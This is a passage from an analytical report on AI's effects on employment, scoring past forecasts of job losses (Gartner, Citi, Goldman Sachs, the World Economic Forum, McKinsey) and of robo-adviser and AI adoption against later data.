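The number of workers an index places in highly exposed occupations depends partly on how it weights tasks. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), the US total falls from 30.1 million to 26.2 million after a single change to the weight given to tasks that look exposed but show no sign of AI use yet.

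### Employment in exposed occupations

Georgieff and Hyee's *Artificial intelligence and employment* (2021) compared AI exposure with employment in 23 countries from 2012 to 2019, before chatbots became common, and found no overall relationship. Among occupations where people used computers a lot, the more exposed ones grew faster.

Findings conflict for the period since 2022. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review, describes a study by Dominski and Lee that links regularly updated exposure scores to a US household survey. Between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, ten extra points of exposure were associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. This effect is very large, since it implies that two occupations 40 points apart would have diverged by 22 to 34 percentage points in two years.

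*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The August 2026 revision, with data to June, puts the relative fall for young workers at 19% and finds no economy-wide displacement. The fall comes mainly from less hiring, not more departures, and is concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in place of people.

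The same researchers caution that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the change.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. In government records of employment by industry, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries had fallen about 16% by the end of 2025, relative to other industries and older workers. In the household survey the gap was about 12%, but it shrank to 2%, too small to distinguish from zero, when they gave equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month.

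They then applied the same exposure ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, and found gaps of about 15 and 18%. Young workers in these industries evidently suffer in downturns even without generative AI. This weakens the case that AI caused the recent gap but doesn't rule it out, because the recent gap is larger than usual for a period without a recession. Employment in the exposed industries also fell among older workers in the earlier episodes, but it did not this time.

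Studies of individual firms also disagree. Meng and Chen cite American evidence that firms adopting AI slowed their junior hiring, Danish evidence of no such effect on early careers, and a study finding that firms using GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts ended as well, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

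Unemployment figures show less damage than hiring figures. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that US unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. These findings do not necessarily contradict the payroll results. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment.

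## Did the dated forecasts of job losses come true?

Among forecasts whose target dates have passed, none that predicted large net job losses came true. American employment grew by 13% in the decade after the research firm Gartner forecast that machines would replace one in three jobs. The bank Citi forecast a cut of about 30% in American bank staff, but banks ended 2025 with almost exactly as many staff as in 2015. Other forecasts covered only displacement, the number of jobs that machines remove. No statistical office counts those jobs, so these forecasts are very hard to prove wrong.

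### One job in three

At a conference in Orlando in October 2014, Gartner's head of research, Peter Sondergaard, predicted that by 2025 "one in three jobs will be converted to software, robots and smart machines" (Barajas, 2014, *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*). The quoted prediction doesn't include a country or a starting number of jobs, so anyone scoring it has to supply both. Contact Center Pipeline (2025) cites BLS figures that put US employment at about 170 million in 2024, 13% more than in 2014. US employment was therefore about 150 million in 2014, and a third of that is 50 million.

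If "converted" meant a net loss, Gartner was forecasting about 100 million US jobs, 41% below the outcome. There was no mass unemployment by the target year either. The unemployment rate was 4.4% in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). If "converted" meant only that machines would take over existing work, the forecast could still be right, because machines could have removed 50 million jobs while employers created 70 million others.

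Gartner's wording shifted. Channel Daily News (2014) reported that Gartner had clarified that the prediction was more about a changing relationship between people and machines. In its press release, Gartner (2014) predicted a surge in new specialised jobs over seven years, including for integration specialists and regulatory analysts. Four months later, according to Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015), Sondergaard expected a third of existing "knowledge worker" jobs to disappear by 2025. This forecast covered a much smaller group of jobs but predicted a much worse outcome for them.

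Forrester, a rival research firm, at least separated losses from gains. In 2016 it forecast that automation would remove 11% of US jobs by 2021 and add 5%, a net loss of 6%, as CIO Dive reported. Employment in 2021 was still recovering from the pandemic, so that year's total is weak evidence about the effect of automation. The Next Web's *Robots will 'steal' six percent of US jobs by 2021, report suggests* (2016) also quotes Forrester's Brian Hopkins as writing that "by 2021 a disruptive tidal wave will begin". That puts the start of the losses in 2021, although the forecast had 11% of jobs gone by then.

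Forrester's *Robots, AI Will Replace 7% Of US Jobs By 2025* made a longer-term forecast, with losses of 16% and gains of 9%. US employment rose over roughly that period, but Forrester could answer that it would have risen more without automation. If the 170 million jobs were 7% fewer than there would otherwise have been, almost 13 million jobs were missing. But an unemployment rate of 4.4% means only seven or eight million people were looking for work. The rest of the missing jobs would have to be explained by people who had stopped looking or held fewer second jobs, so a net loss of 7% looks unlikely.

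### Bank staff

Citi's forecast is the easiest to score because it has a baseline, a named data source and a target year. In *Digital Disruption*, Ghose, Tian and colleagues (2016) expected bank staff in the United States and Europe to fall by about 30% between 2015 and 2025, mainly because of automation in retail banking. They expected the annual decline, which had been about 2%, to rise to 3% as banks closed branches. They estimated that about 65% of staff in a retail bank with many branches did processing work that machines could eventually do.

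Citi's forecast was slightly inconsistent. A fall of 3% a year comes to 26% over ten years, but the figures it published for 2025 imply a cut of 30% in the United States and 38% in Europe.

| Bank staff | 2015 | Citi's forecast for 2025 | Outcome at end of 2025 | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.57 million | 1.8 million | 2.56 million | -30% |
| Europe (28 countries) | 2.89 million | 1.8 million | 2.4 to 2.7 million (estimate) | -24% to -33% |

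Citi forecast more job losses than occurred. The actual US employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Credit Intermediation and Related Activities* (2026), the same series that Citi used. Citi's analysts had noted that US bank employment had been fairly stable since 2009, and a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

The European outcome is an estimate because Citi's total included Britain, which has since left the EU and is no longer in its statistics. The European Central Bank's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026) reports that EU bank staff fell 0.80% in 2025, and an earlier ECB release, reprinted by Debrecen Sun (2022), reports a fall of 0.85% in 2021. If staff had fallen at about that rate every year, Citi's 28 countries would have had about 2.7 million bank staff in 2025. At the 2% a year that Citi observed before 2016, they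 would have had about 2.4 million. Citi's forecast required a fall of 4.6% a year.

Citi's American forecast of 1.8 million jobs is not directly comparable with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Depository Credit Intermediation* (2025), which shows 1,780,900 jobs in November 2025. That series covers only institutions that take deposits, while Citi's baseline also included other lenders and related businesses, so the close match does not show that the forecast was accurate.

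Even a correct forecast of total job losses would not have shown that automation caused them. Between 2008 and 2014, bank employment fell by 31% in Greece, 30% in Denmark, 29% in Ireland and 27% in Spain, but by only 6% in Germany and 3% in France. Ghose and colleagues attribute the large falls to the financial crisis and to mergers. Branches did keep closing, and the number of bank offices in the EU fell by 2.62% in 2025, three times as fast as the number of staff. That fits another of Citi's expectations, that banks would move people from handling transactions to giving advice.

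In 2019, Wells Fargo's analysts made a smaller forecast, that US banks would lose 200,000 jobs, or a little over a tenth, by 2029. If the whole loss were still to come, deposit-taking institutions would have to cut about 50,000 jobs a year from the end of 2025, or 2.8% a year. That pace is possible. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Finance and Insurance* (2026), which covers all lenders and includes the self-employed, shows falls of 2.4% in both 2023 and 2024, then a slight rise in 2025. Interest rates had risen sharply just before the falls, which hurt mortgage lending, so software is not the obvious explanation for them.

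The starting year matters as much as the data series. On that wider measure, lenders lost 131,000 jobs between 2021 and 2025, two-thirds of the Wells Fargo figure, but almost none if the count starts from Citi's 2015 baseline.

### Truck drivers

In 2017 economists at Goldman Sachs forecast that self-driving vehicles could cost American drivers 25,000 jobs a month, or 300,000 a year. The Drive's *Self-Driving Cars Could Steal 300,000 American Jobs a Year, Goldman Sachs Says* puts their baseline at about 4 million professional drivers in 2014, 3.1 million of them truck drivers. At that rate, all 4 million jobs would be gone in a little over 13 years.

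Headlines about Goldman Sachs's forecast of driver job losses usually left out the starting date. The losses would come when the spread of autonomous vehicles peaked, which was "several decades away" according to the CNBC report reposted in Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Could Cost America's Professional Drivers Up To 25,000 Jobs*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* puts the start about 25 years ahead, around 2042. FreightWaves' *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs* reports far fewer trucking jobs in 2025 than the BLS had first estimated, but this doesn't confirm Goldman's forecast, because driverless trucks aren't yet viable and so can't explain the difference.

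24/7 Wall St.'s *How Self-Driving Trucks Will Take Over Truck Driving Jobs* (2018) predicted that the losses would arrive "slowly over the next decade", less than half Goldman's horizon. The same article cited an opposite forecast from the American Trucking Associations, the industry's trade body, that a shortage of 48,000 drivers would grow to 175,000 by 2025. A shortage is difficult to measure because it is the gap between the number of drivers firms want and the number they can find at the pay they offer. Still, the lower count of trucking jobs in 2025 does not suggest that firms were desperate to hire.

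The Economic Policy Institute's table also mixes a dated forecast with an estimate of exposure. Its title refers to Goldman's forecast of 300,000 job losses a year, but the table contains a different estimate, credited to Ed Wytkind, that 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million driving jobs are "threatened". That estimate gives no year.

### How employers' plans become global totals

The World Economic Forum bases its job totals on surveys of large employers' plans. For its first *Future of Jobs* report, in 2016, it asked 371 companies how employment in different types of jobs would change by 2020, then scaled up the answers using employment data for 15 economies. It repeated the exercise in 2018 and 2020, with some changes in method.

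| Survey | Companies | Target year | Jobs lost | Jobs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 371 | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million |
| 2018 | 313 | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million |
| 2020 | 291 | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million |

The forecast of jobs lost rose more than tenfold between the first two surveys, and a net loss became a large net gain. Employers' plans cannot have changed that much in two years, so most of the jump must come from the method. In 2018 the Forum asked companies with about 15 million employees which roles were growing and which were declining. The companies expected to lose roughly 0.98 million jobs in declining roles and add 1.74 million in growing ones. The Forum then applied those proportions to non-farm workers in large firms worldwide. Each job in the survey therefore stood for about 76 jobs in the published total, and a mistake of 10,000 jobs in the companies'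 answers would change the total by about 760,000.

Scaling up in this way assumes that companies that didn't answer have the same plans as those that did. It also assumes that personnel managers know how many people they will employ in four or five years, and the pandemic upset any such plans made in 2016 or 2018. The 2016 total is also not a forecast of jobs lost to automation, because it covered all the changes that employers expected to disrupt the labour market, including demographic and economic ones.

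National statistics are not precise enough to check totals of this size. The 15 economies in the 2016 survey had nearly 1.9 billion workers, so the forecast net loss of 5.1 million was less than 0.3% of their jobs, a smaller share than an ordinary recession eliminates. For 2025, the closest check is a June 2026 review by the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, which found that large-scale displacement by AI remained limited. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites that review, along with an assessment from Yale's Budget Lab that found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment. Neither gives a number comparable to the Forum's 85 million. A fair test would be to count the staff in each role at the same companies again.

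McKinsey's larger forecast, from 2017, was that automation could displace 400 to 800 million people worldwide by 2030. The lower figure was the midpoint of its scenarios for how quickly employers would adopt the technology, so the commonly quoted range leaves out the slower half, which went down to almost zero. The midpoint assumed that machines would take over about 15% of the world's working hours. Reaching 400 million at a steady pace would have meant about 31 million people a year for 13 years. If 100 million had lost their jobs to automation by the end of 2026, the pace would have to rise to 75 million a year for the remaining four. The true count so far is unknown, but even call centres, where chatbots can do some of the same work as staff, have lost a much smaller share of their jobs than 15%.

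### Call centres, where both sides have a number

Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The company compared each quarter since 2009 with the same quarter a year earlier, and employment was lower in only the latest eight of the 70 comparisons. The most recent fall was the steepest.

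In the Philippines, one of the main places where foreign companies send contact-centre work, employment in the industry rose in 2025, by contrast. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports the local industry association's figure of 1.68 million workers in contact centres and related business services. The Straits Times puts the 2025 increase at roughly 60,000, or 3.7%.

Both numbers can be right. The Philippine figure includes back-office work as well as phone calls, and one country can gain jobs while the world loses them. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries, and some of their work may have moved abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software handles language. But Revelio Labs also found that call-centre employment had stalled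 or fallen in middle-income countries, which is harder to reconcile with steady Philippine growth. The association also has an interest in showing that AI is good for its members. Its industry once aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028 in the wider outsourcing sector, but has since cut its best case to 2.14 million, which would make the original target 17% too high.

Employment growth in the Philippines does not rule out displacement by AI. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. If every Philippine worker in the industry had gained that much in 2025, the industry could have done the previous year's work with 13% fewer people, about 210,000 out of 1.62 million. Since employment still rose by 60,000, a forecaster could say that AI displaced 210,000 jobs and new work created 270,000. A sceptic could put displacement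 at zero with the same payroll total, because nobody need have been dismissed.

The same arithmetic makes every forecast of gross job losses hard to test, because official totals report only the net change, which is jobs created minus jobs removed. Forrester forecast that 16% of jobs would be lost and 9% created, a net loss of 7%. Losses of 26% and gains of 19%, or losses of 8% and gains of 1%, would produce the same net figure. Anyone can therefore defend or dispute a forecast of job losses by assuming that more or fewer jobs were created.

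Forecasters can fairly reply that their number describes a loss compared with what would otherwise have happened. That claim becomes testable once they name a comparison. Revelio Labs compared call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. Employment in the two moved together until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but since then only office work has kept growing. This is better evidence of an effect from AI than any of the national totals above, but anything else that hurt only call centres after 2022 would produce the same gap. For example, proposals in the United States to discourage companies from sending calls abroad could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines even before the proposals become law.

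Another reply is that companies cut jobs by leaving them unfilled. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing US hiring instead of raising unemployment, which fits the payroll findings for workers in their early twenties. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) found that outsourcing revenue in the Philippines was still rising while employment growth slowed, as one would expect if each worker were handling more work. Slower hiring hurts people looking for a first job, but Gartner and Citi forecast that jobs would disappear, so a reader who planned for mass redundancies in 2025 prepared for the wrong thing.

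Forecasters can also argue that they were early. This is somewhat persuasive for customer service, because software could not hold a conversation in 2016 and now it can. L.E.K. Consulting's *Why Call Centers Will Not Disappear as Soon as You Think* accepted that AI could transform the industry but disputed the speed, and a 5.3% fall since 2023 is consistent with that view. However, the date was part of the forecast, and companies acted on it. If the date can be pushed back indefinitely, the forecast becomes only an estimate of how exposed jobs are to automation.

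## How have forecasts of software and AI adoption fared so far?

Robo-advice, in which software invests customers' savings, is one of the few software markets with well-known forecasts whose target date has passed. The best-known forecast for 2020 was almost five times too high, while another from the same year came within 6%, partly by luck. For AI, McKinsey's 2013 estimate of the value that automating office work would create by 2025 looks much too high. Surveys of how many people and companies use AI in 2026 differ so widely that the same adoption forecast could look right or wrong depending on the survey.

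### The robo-adviser forecasts of 2015

Customers of a robo-adviser answer questions about their goals, when they will need the money and how much risk they can tolerate. An algorithm then puts their savings into one of several ready-made portfolios, usually of cheap index funds. The investment research company Morningstar (2025) reviewed 16 large American services and found a median fee of 0.25% of assets a year, compared with about 1% for a traditional adviser.

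In June 2015 the consultancy A.T. Kearney forecast that robo-advisers would manage $2.2 trillion for Americans by 2020. It expected their share of all investable assets to rise from 0.5% to 5.6%, according to InvestmentNews' *Most investors likely to use robo-advice*. In an accompanying survey of 4,000 consumers with money to invest, only 20% had heard of robo-advisers, but 69% said they were at least somewhat likely to use one. More than half of that 69% chose the weakest option, "somewhat likely", which is easy to say about an unfamiliar service.

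The consultancy KPMG (2016) reprinted A.T. Kearney's forecast year by year, so readers can see when it went wrong. The actual totals come from Aite Group's *U.S. Digital Investment Management Market Monitor* (2021), which drew on interviews with the largest providers and their regulatory filings. Aite Group counted $460 billion at the end of 2020 and gave growth rates of 31% for that year and 16% for 2019, which imply the totals for the end of 2019 and 2018.

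| Year | A.T. Kearney's path | Aite Group's count | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.9 trillion | $303 billion | +197% |
| 2019 | $1.5 trillion | $351 billion | +327% |
| 2020 | $2.2 trillion | $460 billion | +378% |

By the end of 2018, the forecast was already three times too high. The market needed to grow by 67% in 2019 to stay on the forecast path, but it grew by 16%. The 2020 figure would have been even lower without that year's 16% rise in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which raised the value of customers' existing investments.

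The market still hasn't reached the $2.2 trillion that A.T. Kearney forecast for 2020. Morningstar put American digital advice at $634 billion to $754 billion in 2024, about 2% of the $36.8 trillion held by households with between $100,000 and $5 million to invest. The total has grown 8 to 13% a year since 2020. At those rates, it would reach $2.2 trillion between 2033 and 2040, 13 to 20 years late. Condor Capital, a wealth manager that regularly reviews these services, estimated that the industry passed $1 trillion in late 2023, according to ThinkAdvisor's *10 Best Robo-Advisors* (2024), but even that is less than half of the forecast.

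### The forecast that came close

In November 2015 the research firm Cerulli Associates forecast that robo-advisers would manage $489 billion in 2020, only 6% above Aite Group's count. Cerulli was also right about the source of the growth. Tom O'Shea, an associate director there, told InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015) that it would come mainly from large retail investment firms entering the market. By the end of 2020, two such firms, Vanguard and Charles Schwab, held $270 billion of the $320 billion at the five largest services, according to InvestmentNews' *Top 5 largest robo-advisers by AUM* (2021).

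Some of this accuracy was luck. Cerulli started from $18.7 billion in 2015 and expected growth of 92% a year, or about $132 billion by the end of 2018. Aite Group's figures imply more than twice that. Growth then slowed sharply, and the two sets of figures happened to match in 2020. Cerulli's starting figure also probably left out services that Aite Group later included, because otherwise the market would have had to grow sixteenfold in three years.

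In 2015, Wealth Professional, a Canadian trade publication, presented both forecasts together and advised financial advisers not to panic yet. A year later, KPMG listed an article about Cerulli's forecast among its sources but showed A.T. Kearney's in its chart. The more dramatic forecast spread more widely, as with the estimates of self-driving cars and jobs at risk.

Global forecasts for 2020 were even further apart. BI Intelligence, Business Insider's research service, expected robo-advisers to manage about $8 trillion, or 10% of all professionally managed money, according to *The Robo-Advising Report*. The research firm MyPrivateBanking forecast $450 billion, excluding some kinds of assets, according to WealthBriefing. The higher forecast is almost 18 times the lower one.

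Worldwide counts are too unreliable to show exactly how wrong each forecast was. Statista put worldwide robo-adviser assets at $240 billion in 2017 and $980.5 billion in 2019, according to InvestmentNews' *Robo-advisers continue swift asset growth* (2020). A change in coverage seems more likely than a fourfold rise, since the American market, by far the largest in 2015, grew by only 16% in the second year. BI Intelligence's forecast of $8 trillion was still far too high on any plausible measure, at about eight times Statista's count for 2019. MyPrivateBanking's forecast was too low, since American services alone held more than $450 billion by the end of 2020.

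### Do services with human advisers count?

A.T. Kearney defined robo-advice for its survey as investing solely online. Most of the money in the 2020 count doesn't fit that definition. Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, by far the largest "robo-adviser" in the United States with $212 billion, was a hybrid, meaning that its customers also planned their finances with a live adviser.

The table below scores both forecasts under three definitions. The middle row subtracts Vanguard's $212 billion from Aite Group's total, on the assumption that Aite Group counted all of it. The last row gives the combined total for the three largest independent companies, Betterment, Personal Capital and Wealthfront.

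| What counts as robo-advice | Assets at end of 2020 | Error of A.T. Kearney's $2.2 trillion | Error of Cerulli's $489 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digital investment services | $460 billion | +378% | +6% |
| The same without Vanguard's hybrid | $248 billion | +787% | +97% |
| Three largest independents | $50 billion | +4,260% | +869% |

The first row is the fair test for Cerulli, which expected established firms to lead. The middle row is closer to what A.T. Kearney's respondents had in mind, and even that is generous, because other services also offered some access to people. The last row is the right test if the forecasts are read as predicting that start-ups would push out the old firms, a reading that was riskiest for investors in those start-ups.

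Since then, the strict definition has become almost useless. Morningstar found only one service left that offers no human advice, and its review opens with "The great robo-advisor disruption never arrived". J.P. Morgan closed its robo-adviser in late 2023. Goldman Sachs launched one in early 2021 and handed its investment platform to Betterment in April 2024.

Low prices did not attract customers as strongly as A.T. Kearney expected, perhaps because the smallest savers did not always get them. Bob Hedges, who wrote its study, had called price a very important reason to switch. But Acorns, an app that invests people's spare change, charged at least $36 a year in 2024, about 2.5% of its estimated average account of $1,425. Someone with $5,000 at Betterment who made no regular deposits paid $48 a year, or almost 1%, the same rate a traditional adviser charges.

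Another problem of definition is whether to count cash. Wealthfront had $88.2 billion on its platform in July 2025, and 53% of it was in cash management, according to Renaissance Capital (2025), a research firm that covers new share listings. Customers had therefore invested only about $41 billion through the software, about 2.6 times the $15.85 billion in investment accounts at the end of 2020. Including cash in only the 2025 figure would make the business appear to have grown more than fivefold.

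### Deloitte's $16 trillion

Cillian Leonowicz, a senior manager at Deloitte, told Silicon Republic (*Robo-advisers*, 2016) that the assets managed by robo-advisers worldwide were expected to grow from $0.5 trillion in 2015 to $16 trillion in 2025, a 32-fold rise, or 41% a year.

Deloitte's forecast for 2025 is out of reach, although there is no agreed worldwide count for that year. The United States had roughly $0.7 trillion in 2024, so the rest of the world would need more than $15 trillion, over 20 times as much, to meet the forecast. In February 2020, LearnBonds.com, another optimistic forecaster, still expected only $2.5 trillion worldwide by 2023, less than a sixth of Deloitte's figure for two years later.

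Deloitte's main error was its starting figure, not its growth rate. MyPrivateBanking expected the worldwide market to reach $20 billion by the end of 2015, one twenty-fifth of Deloitte's starting figure. Even in 2017, Statista's count was only about half of what Deloitte had given for 2015. Had Deloitte applied its 32-fold growth to $20 billion, it would have forecast $640 billion, which is less than the worldwide market today but the right order of magnitude.

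A.T. Kearney also overestimated the existing market. Its 0.5% share for 2015 implies about $150 billion to $200 billion, around ten times Cerulli's $18.7 billion. Cerulli then forecast a 26-fold increase in five years, while A.T. Kearney forecast only about 11- to 15-fold. Cerulli expected faster growth but was accurate because it started from a much smaller market. IFR's forecast of a million service robots in 2022 failed partly because it also started from too high a figure. In both cases, the starting figure deserved more scrutiny than the growth rate.

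### McKinsey's trillions for 2025

McKinsey's 2013 report *Disruptive technologies* estimated how much twelve technologies would be worth to the world economy each year by 2025. Omohundro (2015), an AI researcher, lists the ranges for the technologies closest to automation. The range with the highest lower bound was $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year, for software that does knowledge work such as analysis, writing and customer service. The range for the internet of things, meaning machines and objects with network connections, was $2.7 trillion to $6.2 trillion, and the range for advanced robotics started at $1.7 trillion.

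The range for knowledge work was surprisingly narrow. Its high end was only 29% above its low end, while the high ends of the other two ranges were more than double their low ends. Yet progress in this technology was arguably the hardest to foresee, because nobody in 2013 had software that could hold a useful conversation or draft a report.

McKinsey's estimate of $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year by 2025 has no exact forecast error, because no statistical office measures "economic impact", which can include benefits that never show up in company accounts, such as time saved. Rough arithmetic can still test whether the estimate is plausible. If an average knowledge worker produces $100,000 of value a year, it equals the output of 52 to 67 million people, or 104 to 134 million at $50,000 each. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that AI could in principle do work equal to 300 million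 full-time jobs. To meet McKinsey's estimate, businesses would have had to automate between a sixth and almost half of that work by 2025.

Even a generous estimate of AI's current contribution falls well short of what was forecast. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 16% of American employees, about 27 million people, used AI daily in the third quarter of 2026. If each of them produced 25% more as a result, well above the 15% gain in the customer-support study in the previous section, they would add the output of 6.8 million workers, or $680 billion at $100,000 per worker. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, so if every other country had gained as much in proportion, the worldwide total would be about $2.7 trillion.

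That is roughly half of McKinsey's lower bound, a year after the target date. The calculation leaves out people who use AI less than daily and software that runs without an employee, so the true figure could be higher. But it assumes that the rest of the world uses AI as much as Americans do, and that every daily user gained a quarter. McKinsey's estimate for 2025 was probably at least double the true figure, and possibly much more.

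The $1.7 trillion robotics estimate fails a similar test. About five million industrial robots were in use in 2025, so each would have to generate $340,000 a year. At $50,000 a worker, that means doing the work of about seven people. Oxford Economics estimated in 2019 that each additional robot displaces only about 1.6 manufacturing workers on average. Advanced robotics presumably includes service robots, which would account for some of the value, but the IFR counted fewer than 250,000 professional ones sold in 2025. The household market is mostly cheap vacuum cleaners, which do not create value on that scale.

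Omohundro's use of these figures shows how an estimate can grow when people repeat it. He wanted a single number for AI and robotics over the following ten years, so he picked five of the twelve technologies and produced the figure in his post's headline, $50 trillion. That was a total through 2025, whereas McKinsey had given yearly amounts for 2025. Adding the categories also risks double counting, because a factory robot full of connected sensors could appear under both robotics and the internet of things.

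### How many companies use AI?

Surveys of AI use give such different results that the choice of survey can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. Even so, forecasts of use should be easier to check than forecasts of AI's value, because researchers can ask about use directly.

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53% of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year. McKinsey's survey finds far higher use among companies than the Census Bureau does. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit. Only companies that use AI can see that effect, so the McKinsey and Census Bureau figures can't cover the same kind of company.

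The main difference is probably business size. The Census Bureau counts each business once, and most American businesses are small. A hypothetical economy of 100 firms shows how much this matters.

| | Small firms | Large firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Workers in each firm | 5 | 500 | |
| Firms that use AI | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Workers in firms that use AI | 90 | 4,000 | 4,090 of 5,450 |

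Here 26% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 75% of workers. A survey that reaches mostly managers at large companies will produce a figure near 75%.

Adoption figures also depend on the threshold for use. In McKinsey's 2018 survey, *Notes from the AI frontier*, respondents said whether their company had embedded a technology in at least one function or business unit, so a bank with 50,000 staff and one chatbot in one department would count as a user. Gallup's lowest threshold gives a figure of 53%, which would include someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up three emails in a year. Counting only daily users lowers the share to 16%.

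Adoption also varies by industry. More than 60% of American computing and publishing firms use AI, over twice the national figure. In McKinsey's 2018 survey, half of the respondents in car-making and assembly said their companies had embedded physical robots, compared with 16% of all respondents. A survey with too many respondents from industries that suit a technology will exaggerate how widely companies use it.

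Any rise in reported AI use between that 2018 result and 2026 reflects both real adoption and a change in what people mean by AI. In 2018 McKinsey listed physical robots and self-driving vehicles among the AI technologies it asked about, so a car plant could count as an AI user because of its robots. For several technologies, at least 20% of respondents said their companies had already embedded them. In 2026 most people answering such a question will think of chatbots.

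Employees and managers can also give different answers about AI use in the same workplace, and company surveys record only the manager's answer. An employee may use a chatbot on a personal phone without the manager knowing, and a company may pay for an AI tool that most of its staff ignore.

A forecast of AI adoption is testable only if it names the survey as well as the year. Suppose someone had forecast that one company in three would use AI by 2030. By McKinsey's survey, that came true years early, since 37% of companies already report an effect on profit. By the Census figures, the share still has to rise by a third in four years.

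### Use has spread faster than profit

AI has spread quickly at work by any of these measures. Less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, about half of American employees used AI at work at least occasionally. Robo-advisers have existed for almost two decades and manage about 2% of the American retail market. A worker can try a chatbot in a few minutes, while a new robo-adviser customer has to hand over savings, often by moving them from another provider.

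It is harder to say whether AI use has beaten forecasts, because the large estimates above were in dollars, not users. The financial gains have clearly lagged. In McKinsey's latest survey, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. That figure is generous, because it counts effects of any size and companies may have trouble separating AI's effect from everything else that changed that year. But total gains could still be growing if the companies that already benefited are now benefiting more.

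One explanation is that most use is still light. Only 16% of employees use AI daily, and an employee who uses it a few times a year will not change a company's profit. Employees may also keep the time they save by working shorter or less hurried days. Falling AI prices should eventually help profits by cutting the cost of each task, but a company whose staff hardly use AI will gain little from them.

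Another possibility is that customers get most of the benefit, as with robo-advisers. Americans held $634 billion to $754 billion in these services in 2024, which would bring in about $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion a year at the median fee of 0.25%. Traditional advisers charging 1% would have collected $6.3 billion to $7.5 billion on the same money. Customers keep the difference of about $5 billion, which would be included in an estimate of economic impact like McKinsey's but not in a survey of company profits.

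The $5 billion is an upper estimate because many of these customers had too little money to interest a traditional adviser, so their savings, though real, are on advice they would not otherwise have bought. The providers earn modest sums. Wealthfront, one of the most successful independents, was worth $2.6 billion when it went public in December 2025, about 3% of the money on its platform. If AI follows the same course, with rivals adopting similar tools and competing on price, its use could keep rising for years without much change in the 37%.

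## Do the errors run in one direction, and do other methods do better?

Forecasts of automation have been too high more often than too low, mostly because of predicted dates for self-driving cars and one-off predictions that made headlines. The IFR, which reissues its forecasts every year, has been too high about as often as too low. No other method avoids large errors. Extrapolating trends has generally worked at least as well as asking experts. Official job projections understate how much the mix of occupations will change, and skilled forecasters in tournaments greatly underestimated AI progress.

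### The scored cases together

The table pools forecasts from the earlier sections if their target dates have passed and the direction of their error is clear. "High" means that the forecast expected more automation than happened, or expected it sooner. Citi's forecast of too few bank staff therefore counts as high, although its percentage error is negative. "Close" means within about 10% of the outcome or, for dates, in the right year. The table leaves out the IFR's same-year and next-year forecasts because they mostly cover the same years as its three-year forecasts.

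| Kind | Forecaster | Quantity | Years ahead | Direction | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | IFR | Industrial robots installed in a year | 3 | 4 high, 2 low, 3 close | -35% to +36% |
| Units | IFR | Professional service robots, forecasts of 2009–2016 | Up to 3 | 1 high, 5 low | -46% to +17% |
| Units | IFR | Professional service robots, forecasts of 2019 and 2020 | 3 | 2 high | +545% and +162% |
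| Units | IFR | Household robots, forecasts of 2013 and 2016 | Up to 3 | 1 low, 1 close | -23%; +2% to +13% |
| Units | IFR | Household robots sold in 2022 and 2023 | 3 | 2 high | About +200% |
| Units | World Economic Forum | Cities with large robotaxi fleets | 1 to 2 | 1 close | -7% |
| Value | IFR | Revenue from professional service robots | Up to 3 | 1 low, 2 close | -27% to +1% |
| Value | IFR | Revenue from household robots | Up to 3 | 1 high | +71% |
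| Value | A.T. Kearney | American robo-advice | 5 | 1 high | +378% |
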